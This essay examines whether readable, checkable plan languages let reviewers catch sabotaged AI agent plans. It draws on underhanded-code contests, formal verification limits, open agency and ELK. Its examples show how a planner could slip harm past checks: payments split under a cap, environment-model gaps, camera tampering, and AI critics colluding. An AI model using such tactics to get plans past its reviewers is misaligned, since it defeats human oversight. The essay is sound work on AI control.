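# Underhanded code and sabotaged plans: can reviewers catch them when plans are readable and checkable?

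## Underhanded plans and the proposal to make plans readable and checkable

Underhanded code is source code that looks correct to reviewers but does something harmful, and its flaw could pass for an honest mistake if a reviewer found it. Similarly, an underhanded plan is a proposed sequence of actions that looks benign to reviewers but serves a harmful end. Such plans have become a practical worry because AI systems now propose actions, such as shell commands, payments and database changes, and a person or another AI system decides whether to allow them. Several researchers have suggested requiring AI systems to write their plans in a form that others can read and that software can check before anything runs. It isn't obvious that this would help, since underhanded code is readable too.

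### What makes code underhanded

*Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (Wheeler, 2020), a study for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, examines code that "appears benign to human review but is actually malicious". In one example from 2003, someone tried to slip a line into the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The line had one equals sign where a reader would expect two. In C, two equals signs compare a pair of values, while one overwrites the first value with the second, so the line changed a value it seemed to test.

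Wheeler deliberately left out obfuscated code, which is visibly hard to read. He mentions a tool that turns any JavaScript program into a long string made from only six different punctuation marks. A reviewer can't tell by looking what the result does, but can reject it for being unreadable. The organisers of the Underhanded C Contest (2015), a competition for malicious programs that pass inspection, called their task in many ways the exact opposite of the older contest for obfuscated C, and they gave more points to short, clear entries.

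Openly malicious code is easy to distinguish from underhanded code. If a program contains a plainly named function that sends the user's passwords to a stranger, any competent reader will see the harm, and the author can't plausibly call it an accident. An ordinary bug is harder to distinguish because it can be identical to underhanded code, so a reader can't tell from the text alone whether the author intended it. Wheeler found that many underhanded samples exploit mistakes that programmers already make in the language used. Apple once shipped a security flaw caused by a duplicated "goto fail" line with misleading indentation, which got past review.

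This is why deniability matters, and why the contest organisers awarded extra points for bugs that could pass as innocent errors. A reviewer who finds such a bug doesn't learn whether it was deliberate, so a malicious author can apologise, fix it and try again. Honest errors are common, so treating every error as sabotage would mostly punish honest people. Similarly, a developer who finds a harmful step in an AI system's plan can't tell from that step alone whether the system plans badly or works against its users, and the two problems call for quite different responses.

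Deniability protects the author from blame, but it doesn't make the flaw harder to detect. A compiler that warns about a single equals sign inside a condition will do so whether the programmer typed it by accident or on purpose.

### From programs to plans

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) define the plan of an AI agent (a system in which a language model chooses and orders actions) as a finite sequence π = (a₁, …, aₙ). Each aᵢ is a concrete action using one of the agent's tools, and is paired with sᵢ, the state just before that action.

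Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its storage bill. The agent proposes to copy 40 folders of old customer records to a cheaper archive, confirm that the copies match, and delete the originals. Each step is sensible and the order is right, but the archive erases its contents after 30 days, so the records would be lost. If somebody spots the 30-day setting beforehand, it looks like an oversight, and it may well be one.

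In most products today the reviewer is the user, who sees one action at a time. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found 15 that pause during a task to ask a person for approval. By their count, no product left safety decisions to a language model alone. Most of the 15 ask about single commands or tool calls. Approval of a whole plan is rarer. They name ACE, an academic design, and Devin, a commercial coding agent that shows its user a plan first and the finished code change later.

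Plan-level review is attractive partly because approving actions one at a time wears people out. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, one request to restructure a login module can set off dozens of approval prompts. Wang and colleagues compare this to browser security warnings, which users click through more than 90% of the time. Reviewing a plan replaces these prompts with one decision. But an abstract plan is easy to take in because it omits details, and a summary would drop one like the archive's 30-day setting.

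A plan in this sense is close to a program. It has ordered steps, conditions ("if the copies match, delete the originals"), parameters (which folders, which archive) and calls to tools. The main difference is where the effects occur. A reviewer can judge a sorting program from its text and the definition of the language, but judging the storage plan also requires knowing how the archive behaves, which the reviewer can't learn from the plan. Many programs also act on the world, so this is a difference of degree, but it accounts for nearly all the difficulty of checking plans. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes input-output relations from input-outcome relations. Without a description of the world, a checker can verify only what goes into a system and what comes out of it, not the later effects that people usually care about.

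### What a checker needs

A plan language is a formal notation in which the planner, whether a person or an AI system, must write its plan before anything runs. Developers have already built several for AI agents. The proposed language would be restricted, leaving out the features that make programs hard to analyse. In the storage case, the planner could write "copy each of these 40 folders" but not "keep copying until the archive is full", because nobody can tell from the text how many copies that would take.

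The restriction guarantees termination, which means that a plan stops after finitely many steps. For example, a plan that copies each of 40 folders once stops after 40 copies. The restriction also makes static checks easier. A static check is an automatic test done without running the plan, such as confirming that every delete step comes after a copy step for the same folder.

The tool tests the plan against a specification, a written statement of what the plan must or must not do. For the storage plan, the specification might be "never delete a record unless another copy exists". Dantas and colleagues express such rules as formulas in temporal logic, a notation for claims about what must happen before, after or until something else. The expression π ⊨ φ means that plan π satisfies rule φ. The tool also needs an environment model, which describes the world the plan will act on. One line might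 be "the archive keeps whatever anyone puts there".

The storage plan passes this check because another copy exists at the moment of deletion, though whoever wrote the rule surely wanted the records to survive. The difference between what a specification forbids and what people would count as harm is the specification gap. If the company tightens the rule to "a copy must exist for seven years", the plan still passes because the environment model omits the 30-day erasure. The records are still lost, but the fault is now in the environment model rather than the rule.

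### The proposal and its proponents

In 2023 Eric Drexler, writing from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed the open agency model as an alternative to the usual picture of advanced AI as a single agent that plans in secret and then acts. In his model, generative systems produce many different proposals, other systems criticise and compare them, and task-bound agents carry out the chosen one in small steps, with schedules and budgets. Because a plan passes from one component to another, it has to exist outside any single model, in a form the next component can act on. Drexler was more cautious about human readers, writing in a footnote that people may be able to interpret plans too, "with caveats", and that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection".

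This applies the rule for obfuscated code to plans. It rules out plans nobody can follow, but not underhanded plans, which come with convincing explanations. To catch those, Drexler relies on critics that are diverse and independent of the planner. The critics need not be weaker than the planner, because his model assigns roles and any role could go to an arbitrarily capable system. In a comment thread, Drexler added that deliberate diversity among AI systems would almost guarantee that their attempts to align with one another fail. If true, this makes it unlikely that a critic would knowingly let a planner's sabotage through. He claims that the whole arrangement is fault-tolerant, meaning that imperfect alignment methods work better in it and failures do less damage. He doesn't claim to prove that any given plan is safe, and he gives no figures for how often critics would catch a bad one.

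Dalrymple and colleagues propose a much more demanding family of designs, with a safety specification, an environment model (they say "world model") and a verifier, which must approve any output of the AI system before it can affect anything. The verifier produces a proof that the output meets the specification, or at least a bound on the probability that it doesn't. Their best argument is that checking such a proof is easy, even though finding a plan together with a proof that it complies may be extremely hard. A few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking, and people would need to understand only that code, not the AI system or even the proof. If this works, reviewers can enforce a specification on a planner far more capable than they are.

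Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only relative to the environment model, and they calculate how much model errors can weaken it. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that provably meets its specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. Over 100 steps, that is about 0.37 for ε = 0.01 and about 0.90 for ε = 0.001. These figures assume that the planner encounters the model's errors by chance. An underhanded planner would look for them, so an ε estimated from ordinary plans is a poor guide to a plan chosen because the model gets it wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues raise a related worry about specifications, that a measurable stand-in for harm may track harm well in normal use but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against the stand-in.

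The paper is a position paper and doesn't report a working system for open-ended plans. Its nearer-term examples are narrow, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Its conclusion calls accurate world models, precise specifications and verification at scale "all difficult problems".

The two proposals are related. Dalrymple, writing as davidad, drafted his own version in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. In a March 2024 note there, he wrote that the draft was largely outdated by Safeguarded AI, his programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which he still considered an open agency architecture. The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said that general-purpose models had improved so fast that funding specialised ones no longer made sense,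 and that the money would do more good in verification tools. By May 2026, Ammann had put cybersecurity first in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, and judged timely international agreement on a "gatekeeper" workflow less likely than before. After a systematic review of 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues concluded that no system yet gives formally grounded guarantees for an agent's plan at the level of the whole task.

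Still, the two ideas make a better case together than either does alone. The planner can only propose plans, and a reviewer may refuse any that are hard to read, which deals with obfuscation. The notation also lacks many of the constructs used to hide underhanded code. Wheeler lists a change of language among his countermeasures, since many tricks that work in C are impossible in Java. The remaining plans should be short enough for a person to read and regular enough for a tool to check every path. Refusing a plan loses little, because generative models can produce many plans and most are discarded anyway. Nobody has to establish intent, because a plan that breaks the specification doesn't run, whether or not the violation was a mistake. Deniability therefore helps the planner much less than it helps the author of a suspicious patch.

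All of this assumes that harm becomes visible when the notation cannot conceal it. The storage plan gives reason to doubt that, because its notation was never misleading.

### Three questions

The proposal can fail in three places, and evidence about one says little about the others.

Two rates measure how well a reader can see the harm in a plan. The catch rate is the share of malicious items that a reviewer or check detects, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Both are needed, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. When malicious plans are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than catches. If 10 of 10,000 plans are malicious, a reviewer with a 90% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate flags 9 malicious plans and about 500 harmless ones. Somebody then has to sort them, and a saboteur can still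 claim that a harmful plan was an honest mistake.

Dalrymple told ARIA that a system which must satisfy a trusted proof checker has to show correctness for every case, while a test suite samples only a few. But someone must write down what counts as harm before a tool can check for it. As proof-writing scales up, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will then need to audit most carefully.

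Even a perfect reviewer can't prevent sabotage if the plan that runs is not the one that was reviewed (a review-execution mismatch). For example, part of the 2024 backdoor in the compression library xz was in the release archives but not in the public source repository that people could read. Security engineers call one form of this problem a time-of-check to time-of-use race. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes this race for agents that use a web browser. A page shows a harmless payee while the user reads and approves, then swaps in another at submission. The proposed defence records the approved recipient and amount, compares them with the outgoing request before it leaves the browser, and aborts if they differ.

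Substitution may not be the main problem, however. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) collects 17 security advisories for products in which a lasting effect fell outside the approval or policy that was supposed to cover it. In 5 of them, something changed after approval, such as a script or a configuration entry, and the approval remained in force. In the other 12, the product did more than the approval named, displayed or recorded, even if nothing changed afterward. The selection rules required a mismatch, so the 17 cases can't show how common mismatches are. But they show that comparing approved values with executed ones is not enough, because in those 12 cases the description was too narrow from the start.

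Common software for building agents allows both failures. According to the same paper, LangChain's approval component matches approvals to waiting calls by their position in a list, and OpenHands executes every waiting action once the user confirms. Neither rechecks the approval policy or the outside world when the tool runs. OpenAI's agent toolkit is stricter and ties each decision to a particular call and a fingerprint of its arguments. But the fingerprint doesn't cover the state sᵢ in which the action runs. If the archive's retention period drops from ten years to 30 days between approval and execution, every argument in the storage plan still matches.

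## Theory: what a check on a restricted plan can and cannot prove

Suppose every approved plan runs exactly as approved. What an automatic check can prove about a plan then depends first on the language the plan is written in. Henry Gordon Rice proved a mathematical limit on such checks for ordinary programming languages in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. A restricted language avoids that limit, but the check takes some computing time. The resulting proof covers only a model of the world, so an underhanded plan can still do harm in ways the model leaves out.

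### Rice's theorem

By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly answer a question about behaviour for every possible program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. One such question is whether a program ever deletes a customer record when it runs. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete", which a simple search can answer.

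The proof uses the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case. Suppose a perfect harm checker existed. Take any program a and any input i, and write a new program that first runs a on i in a sealed-off area, where it can do no damage, and then deletes the customer records. The new program deletes the records if and only if a stops on i, so checking it for harm would solve the halting problem for a and i. Since this would work for every program and input, a perfect harm checker can't exist. The same argument works with any other harmful act at the end, such as leaking a password or paying a stranger.

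The theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every program. It allows one that is right about many programs and rejects the rest. The designer of a checker therefore has to choose which way to err. A checker that passes only what it can prove harmless will never let a harmful program through, but it will flag some harmless ones. For a reviewer worried about sabotage, this is clearly the better choice, even with more false alarms.

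A reviewer can also make the task easier by checking a plan for a specific problem. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, distinguishes analysis, in which a tool has to discover true statements about a program, from verification, in which it only checks a statement that somebody supplies. The paper proves a version of Rice's theorem for both and makes precise the common belief that analysis is harder. Asking whether a plan ever pays more than a set limit is verification, so it is easier than asking what the plan will do, but someone has to think of the limit first.

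### What a restricted language regains

Rice's theorem applies to languages that can express any computation. If a plan language bans recursion and allows only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start, every plan in it eventually stops. Each single action stops, and so does any sequence of parts that stop, any choice between them, or any set number of repetitions of one. Every plan in the language is built from these.

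However, knowing that a program always stops doesn't make every question about its behaviour answerable. For example, a program could take a number n, run a second program for at most n steps, and delete the records if the second program has stopped by then. The first program always stops. But to find out whether any n leads to a deletion, a checker would have to find out whether the second program ever stops, which is the halting problem again. This difficulty arises because n has no upper limit. If n can't exceed a million, a checker can try every value.

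So the environment model has to be finite too. A finite model M has a finite list of possible states (which folders exist, how much each account holds), a list of the states in which a plan might start, and a rule for what each action can do in each state. A terminating plan p then has only finitely many runs, meaning ways it can unfold. A checker can list the runs, test each one against the specification S, and pass the plan only if all of them satisfy S. This check always finishes and gives a correct answer about M.

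M also has to be one particular finite model. In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no procedure can decide, for every statement in first-order logic (the logic of "for all" and "there exists"), whether it holds in all finite models. This limit can affect a company that wants a single approval to cover any number of suppliers, with any pattern of relations between them, if its rules are expressive enough. The limit doesn't apply if the company checks the plan against this month's supplier list, because that list describes a single finite model.

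Checking every branch of a program can catch flaws that testing misses. Course slides in the University of Waterloo's *W13 Review* show a program with a branch that runs only if a hash of the input (a scrambled number computed from it) equals 10. Testers who try random inputs may never enter that branch, so a flaw inside it can survive extensive testing. A checker that ignores the condition and examines both branches can't miss the flaw, although it may raise an alarm about a branch that could never run.

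### The cost of checking every run

A plan to pay 30 invoices, each only if the goods have arrived, has 30 independent yes/no branches and so 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible paths. A checker that tests a million paths a second would take about 18 minutes to test them all. With 60 invoices, it would take more than 36,000 years.

Symbolic methods use a formula to describe many runs of such a plan at once, so the checker doesn't have to follow each path separately. If the rule is that the plan may never spend more than a fixed sum, the checker only has to add up the 30 invoice amounts, which gives the total spent in the worst case, when all the goods have arrived. If the rule applies to each invoice separately, the checker has to check 60 small cases, two per invoice, because no other branch affects the result.

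These shortcuts work because the branches don't interact. If the plan is instead full of cross-conditions, such as "pay invoice 7 only if invoice 3 or invoice 12 is still open", the checker must find out whether any combination of arrivals leads to a forbidden payment. This amounts to the satisfiability problem, which no known method solves quickly in all cases. Modern solvers often handle thousands of such conditions quickly, but some much smaller sets take impractically long to solve.

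A plan that is certain to stop can still take far too long to run. Ten nested loops of a thousand turns each make 10³⁰ steps, which would take about 30 trillion years at a billion steps a second. A useful plan language therefore needs an explicit limit on the number of steps.

When an exact answer takes too much computation, a checker can use a cautious estimate. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) does this for agents that work with uncertain facts, for example when a classifier gives only a probability that a document is confidential. Finding the exact worst-case risk requires a calculation of exponential size, so the paper replaces it with a much smaller one that never underestimates the risk. If R is the true risk of a violation, R′ the estimate and τ the limit, then R′ ≥ R, so R′ ≤ τ guarantees that R ≤ τ. Compared with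 an exact check, the estimate lets no additional bad actions through, but it blocks some acceptable actions because their estimated risk is over the limit even though their true risk is under it.

In a small finite model, a checker that lists every run can be both sound (it passes nothing that breaks the rule) and complete (it passes everything that obeys the rule). Dantas and colleagues found no approach for AI agents that achieved both while scaling to large problems, preserving the meaning of the original requirements and keeping the agent useful.

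### How a harmful plan can pass

Write runs(p, M) for the set of runs that plan p can have in model M. The checker then applies this test:

p passes if and only if every run r in runs(p, M) satisfies S.

This formula has no term for harm, which depends on what happens when p runs in the real world, W. An underhanded plan passes S in M and does harm in W.

Suppose this has happened, and let r describe the actual events in the vocabulary of M, say as a list of payments with amounts and payees. If r isn't among the runs that M predicted, then M is wrong about W, as it was about the archive in the storage plan.

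Otherwise r is one of the predicted runs. Since the plan passed, r satisfies S, so S allows something harmful. If a better rule in the same vocabulary would have singled out r, the specification gap is at fault. Sometimes no such rule exists because the harm depends on a fact that M leaves out, so a harmful event and a harmless one have identical descriptions. In that case too, the harm got through because M differs from W, even though everything in M was true.

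These are the only possibilities if the checker itself works, which it may not, since people have found bugs even in formally verified software. Termination closes neither gap, because the argument doesn't depend on the length of a run, and a harmful run can be very short. A faster or more powerful checker doesn't close them either, because it computes the same test with the same S and M.

Even a rule that somebody did think of may be written into S incorrectly. People usually state requirements in ordinary sentences, which a person or program then has to translate. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a standard notation for planning problems, had the right meaning. Far more of the translations were grammatical, which is dangerous because a checker will accept a well-formed statement of the wrong requirement and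 prove things about it.

### Nine payments of 9,900

A company lets an AI agent draw up payment plans. It wants a manager to review any large purchase, so the specification contains one rule, that a plan may not pay any invoice of $10,000 or more. The agent submits a plan that pays one supplier $89,100 in nine payments of $9,900, all for a single purchase that the manager would have refused. The plan passes the check because it has no branches, stops after nine payments, and keeps each payment under the limit. The check modeled every payment correctly, so the fault is in the specification, which limits the size of each invoice even though the company wanted to stop large sums from leaving without review.

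Suppose the company adds a rule that no supplier may receive $50,000 or more under one plan. The checker adds up the payments, gets 89,100 and rejects the plan. The sum takes no time to compute and requires no new facts, since every payment already names its payee. The rule also achieves more than this one rejection. However a planner divides $89,100 into smaller invoices, the total stays the same, so within one plan and for one supplier the loophole is closed. (Over several plans it stays open, unless the model keeps a record of what earlier plans paid.)

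Now the agent sends five of the payments to one supplier and four to another, for totals of $49,500 and $39,600. Both totals are under $50,000, so the plan passes again, although the same person owns both firms. No rule about amounts and payees can distinguish this plan from an honest one that pays two unrelated firms the same sums, because ownership isn't in the model. The company could lower the cap until both plans fail, but that would also block a lot of ordinary business.

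To catch the split, the company has to add ownership to the model and limit the total per owner. The new limit is as easy to check as the old one, but the facts behind it are much harder to get right. Someone has to collect ownership records, keep them current and decide who counts as the owner when a relative or a shell company holds the shares. If the records are wrong, the checker will pass the plan and the proof will still be correct.

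Still, each rule makes fraud harder and leaves more people and documents that could expose it. If the invoice rule is the only one, a dishonest planner can evade it just by using smaller invoices. The supplier rule forces it to find a second supplier, and the ownership rule forces it to find one whose link to the first is not on record. The rules also flag some honest plans, which a person then has to investigate. For example, a supplier might well make nine real deliveries at $9,900 each. No limit on totals can prove that the goods exist.

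Risks that are each below a limit can also exceed it when combined. In an example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, an agent tries to send an outside service text that draws on two messages, which the policy forbids if either message is about a certain company. A classifier puts the probability at 0.45 for one message and 0.25 for the other, so both pass if the limit is 0.50 for each message. But the probability that at least one is about the company could be as high as 0.70, and would be about 0.59 if the two were independent. Their method bounds this combined risk, much as the supplier rule adds up invoices. It assumes that an attacker can't influence how often the classifiers fail, which the paper doesn't test. A planner that chooses the wording of its own documents may be able to influence this.

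### Is checking easier than planning?

The company in the example improved its rules after each bad plan. Alignment researchers have argued for years about whether the company or the planner would win such a contest if the planner were very capable, usually by debating whether checking is easier than generating.

The optimistic side has a good mathematical model, but it gives weaker support than it seems to, because it compares checking with solving only for problems whose solutions are easy to check. John D. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) uses factoring as its example. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes, recovering them from the product is practically impossible, while checking a proposed answer takes a split second. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check in this sense NP. Most of them believe, though nobody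 has proved, that some of these problems are hard to solve.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks the pattern is much more general. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues from practical experience that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

Reviewers of plans have two further advantages, both limited by the model the checks use. First, the planner must pass every check, while the reviewer needs only one to fail. If five independent checks each catch half of all bad plans, only about 3% of bad plans get past all five. But five checks that share a model without ownership aren't independent, because they will all miss the second supplier. Second, a checker can exhaustively search a short plan in a restricted language, including its rarely used branches, but the search covers only the runs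 in M.

A check that is easy to run also helps whoever has to pass it. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) studies a language model that must write text under constraints and can ask a verifier whether its text so far can still be completed acceptably. Even in very simple settings, access to the verifier can make an intractable problem tractable. The result isn't about sabotage, but a dishonest planner could use the same help as an honest one, so a company should care how many drafts a planner may submit and whether anyone looks at the rejected ones.

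### Wentworth's objection

The halting problem is a counterexample to the general claim that checking a program is easier than writing one. Anybody can write a program that stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it stops. However, a reviewer doesn't have to judge every program. If it isn't obvious that a program stops, the reviewer can ask for a simpler one or for a proof. A restricted plan language can go further and exclude programs that might not stop, which is a complete answer to the halting example. It is a less complete answer to a hostile planner, which has no reason to submit a plan that looks doubtful and may instead submit a harmful one that looks obviously fine.

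John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, has a more practical objection. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he claims that most of the goods in his house are bad in ways he never noticed and would have paid to avoid, because a buyer doesn't know what to pay attention to. He expects the same when people delegate work to AI systems. In the discussion below the essay, he gives an example that involves both gaps, in which a contractor sends him a big piece of C code. Formal verification could in principle show that the code does what he wants and has no security holes. In practice, he thinks, writing down what he wants in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code, and a security expert would still be very suspicious of the verifier's assumptions.

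Wentworth sees approximately zero chance that Christiano is basically right about this, although he thinks there is a significant chance that people will successfully delegate most alignment work to AI systems. Commenters replied that a shopper with an hour to spare needs only a decent refrigerator, not the best one. Others in the wider dispute point out that "easier than generating" was never supposed to mean "easy", and that finding a refrigerator's faults is still much easier than building a better one.

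That seems right about refrigerators, but it doesn't help much with plans. A reviewer can be better at checking than at planning and still catch too little when the planner is trying to get something through. For routine plans, though, writing specifications is less work than Wentworth's example suggests. The customer's specification is used for only one app, while a company can write a rule on supplier totals once and apply it to every later payment plan.

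Human or AI critics can do part of the reviewer's work. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, alignment researcher Jan Leike observes that people are poor at finding all the bugs in a large code base but can much more easily judge whether a bug that a language model points out is real. The same should hold for plans, because a harmful run is short evidence that anyone can follow step by step. One defender of the optimistic view reports that laypeople can recognise the tricks in Underhanded C Contest entries fairly quickly once somebody points them out, though this is an impression rather than a count.

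A plan is hardest to judge when the critics find nothing wrong with it. One harmful run proves that a plan is bad, but proving it good requires ruling out harm in every run, and fixing faults as they come up never shows that none remain. Exhaustive checking provides that proof within a finite model. For harm outside S and M, the reviewer can only hope that the critics looked in the right place.

A related argument is that some flaws may be too subtle for people to confirm even with help. Nobody would notice such flaws, so the lack of known examples is little evidence against them. Defenders answer that people can look for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and that they can settle an argument about a software flaw by demonstrating it on a running system. That is a fair answer for programs in a test environment, but nobody can settle an argument about a plan to delete the only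 copy of something in the same way.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that inspection can work at all against an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is more capable than its reviewers. In *AGI Ruin*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) last updated in 2025, he writes that an AGI's outputs pass through a huge and partly unknown domain, the real world, before they have consequences. He concludes that humans "cannot inspect an AGI's output to determine whether the consequences will be good". He gives the example of a thirteenth-century reader who studies a correct design for an air conditioner and still doesn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on regularities of nature that the reader doesn't know about.

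He also poses a dilemma. If the system can make plans that people couldn't make, it knows something about the world that they don't, so they can't work out all the results of its plans from their own knowledge. If they can work out all the results, the system is much weaker than they are in that domain. In the terms used above, M contains what the reviewers know, and in the first case the plan works through things in W that are missing from M.

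Christiano calls the claim that people couldn't verify such proposals "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because it fits so badly with experience in research and development. He also rejects the idea that everything depends on one decisive act by one system, and he expects AI systems to become useful at finding problems in proposals before they become catastrophically dangerous. A thirteenth-century reader who couldn't follow the air conditioner's design could still have built one and felt the air. Much of research and development relies on trials of this kind. His appeal to experience is weaker for plans whose harm is irreversible or arrives late, such as the storage plan, because trials work badly for them.

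Restricting the plan language is a different reply, which Yudkowsky half concedes in MIRI's essay. He allows that a superintelligence might be unable to defeat a person in a very simple realm such as "logical tic-tac-toe". Reviewing a plan is somewhat closer to that realm when the notation has only a few actions, all with well-understood effects. For paying invoices, the restriction sacrifices almost nothing, since the company never wanted a payment method that its accountants couldn't foresee. But the dilemma remains for plans to do something that nobody yet knows how to do. Either the notation leaves out the new step, or it includes an action whose effects the model describes badly.

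Yudkowsky also expects sufficiently intelligent AI systems to collude when people have them check one another's work, whereas Drexler expects deliberate diversity among the systems to prevent this. Nobody can test either prediction until such systems exist. A small proof checker can't collude, which is a good reason to prefer it to an AI reviewer wherever S can express the harm.

### Plans that tamper with the evidence

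*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes one of the hardest cases for a reviewer. In this hypothetical case, an AI system operates the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The system predicts what the security camera will show after each of many possible sequences of actions. Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the predicted picture. One sequence might replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera, and its predicted picture would still look perfect.

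An obvious remedy is to install more cameras, perhaps with some watching the others. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, since it may fail against a sophisticated enough plan. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) is somewhat more hopeful. If there are several measurements, or one rich one such as a video, real successes and faked ones may differ in structure, and a detector could exploit the difference. The paper calls this view "quite speculative".

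Christiano and colleagues would rather use the information the system already has. To predict the picture correctly, its predictor must in some sense represent the fact that the camera no longer shows the room. They consider training an additional component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "is the diamond still on the pedestal?", using simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training. One translates what the predictor represents into human terms. The other predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that answer. Their answers match on every simple case and differ only when a plan is good enough to fool people.

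Attempts to favour the honest reporter have run into counterexamples. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters for more variable answers, because a reporter that imitates people answers "yes" for both a real diamond and a convincing fake. But a reporter can earn that reward without becoming more honest, by choosing at random among the situations that would fit the picture. The centre's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes testing whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. A reviewer could then reject the plan knowing only that something unusual produced the picture, without understanding the trick.

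People judge the SmartVault by its pictures because they can't follow its actions. A readable plan language would let them judge the actions. An instruction to replace the object on the pedestal would then appear in the text. This removes the crudest tampering, but not actions that affect the camera in a way the environment model omits. Christiano and colleagues mention the option of avoiding systems that choose incomprehensible plans for their predicted results, but they worry that such systems may turn out to be very effective and that somebody will then build and deploy them despite the risk. If so, the protection that a plan language gives will depend partly on how much performance its users have to give up.

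## Contests: malicious programs written to look correct

Since 2004, programmers have competed to write harmful programs that a reader would approve. Most of the public samples of underhanded code that Wheeler collected come from these contests. The samples show how the tricks work and how many of them a more restrictive language would prevent.

### How the contests worked

Daniel Horn held the Obfuscated V Contest in the autumn of 2004. Despite its name, it asked for underhanded code, specifically a short C or C++ program that seemed to count votes correctly but miscounted them. Some entries miscounted only on election day, so testing them on any other day would not reveal the fault.

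One of the entrants was Scott Craver, now a professor at Binghamton University. According to the Underhanded C Contest's *FAQ*, he was impressed that a program that only counts characters in a file could fail on one specific day. He started the contest in 2005 and ran it until 2009, then again from 2013 to 2015, with a new task each time. He chose C over Java because C gives programmers far more ways to go wrong at the hardware level.

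Entrants explained their trick in a separate "spoiler" file, so the judges could first read the program without knowing how the trick worked. A visual trick, such as a letter l that looks like the digit 1, scored as well as a deep technical one. Entries scored better if they still looked innocent in an editor with syntax highlighting.

The judges knew that every entry was malicious, so the contests give no false alarm rate. They also give no catch rate, because the organisers didn't record what share of the tricks the judges found unaided. Craver (2009), in *2008 Winners*, says only that working out the underhanded behaviour of more than 100 entries "wasn't easy". The Underhanded C site also publishes mainly winners and runners-up, which are the entries most likely to fool people. The contests can therefore show that a trick is possible, but not how often it would get past a reviewer who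 has many harmless programs to read.

### Faking a warhead

Craver set the 2015 task with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce the danger from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In the scenario, two countries have agreed to destroy warheads, and inspectors must confirm that each warhead is real. A gamma-ray scan would confirm this but would also reveal secrets of the weapon's design. The countries therefore agree on a program that compares the scan with a reference scan and shows the inspectors only "yes" or "no".

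Entrants wrote the function that makes this comparison. Its inputs are two lists, one for each scan, of gamma-ray counts in narrow energy bands, or bins, and a threshold for how similar the lists must be. The function had to work properly on ordinary data but accept a fake under conditions that the host country could arrange.

At the time, no standards existed for writing or reviewing code for arms-control verification, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*.

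*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) reports that about a third of the 40-odd entries used the same flaw. When a calculation has no defined result, such as 0/0, the computer stores a special value called not-a-number, or NaN. Further arithmetic on a NaN usually gives another NaN, and checking whether a NaN is less than a number always gives "false". Suppose a program computes a similarity score and answers "no" if the score is below a threshold and "yes" otherwise. If the score is NaN, the program answers "yes" because the comparison with the threshold gives "false".

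In Peter Eastman's version, the program subtracts the normal background radiation from each scan and replaces any negative result with zero. If an object stayed at or below background in every bin, all its values would be zero, the score would be 0/0, which gives NaN ("not a number"), and the object would pass as a warhead. If the last test instead answered "yes" only when the score was at least the threshold, NaN would produce a "no".

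Few of the NaN entries reached the shortlist. Some required the host to corrupt the input, and others divided without first checking for zero, which experienced C programmers notice at once. Michael Dunphy checked for zero but left out an "&", so the check set a warning flag that never reached the rest of the program.

### The winning entry

Linus Åkesson won with a 66-line program, described in *Faking Fissile Material* (Åkesson, 2016). C can store a fractional number in 8 bytes or in 4. Åkesson wrote a header (a file of shared definitions) that defines the type `float_t` as the 8-byte kind, while C's standard mathematics header normally defines it as the 4-byte kind. One of his two source files used his header and the other used the standard one, so the main function passed lists of 8-byte numbers to a comparison function that read them as 4-byte numbers.

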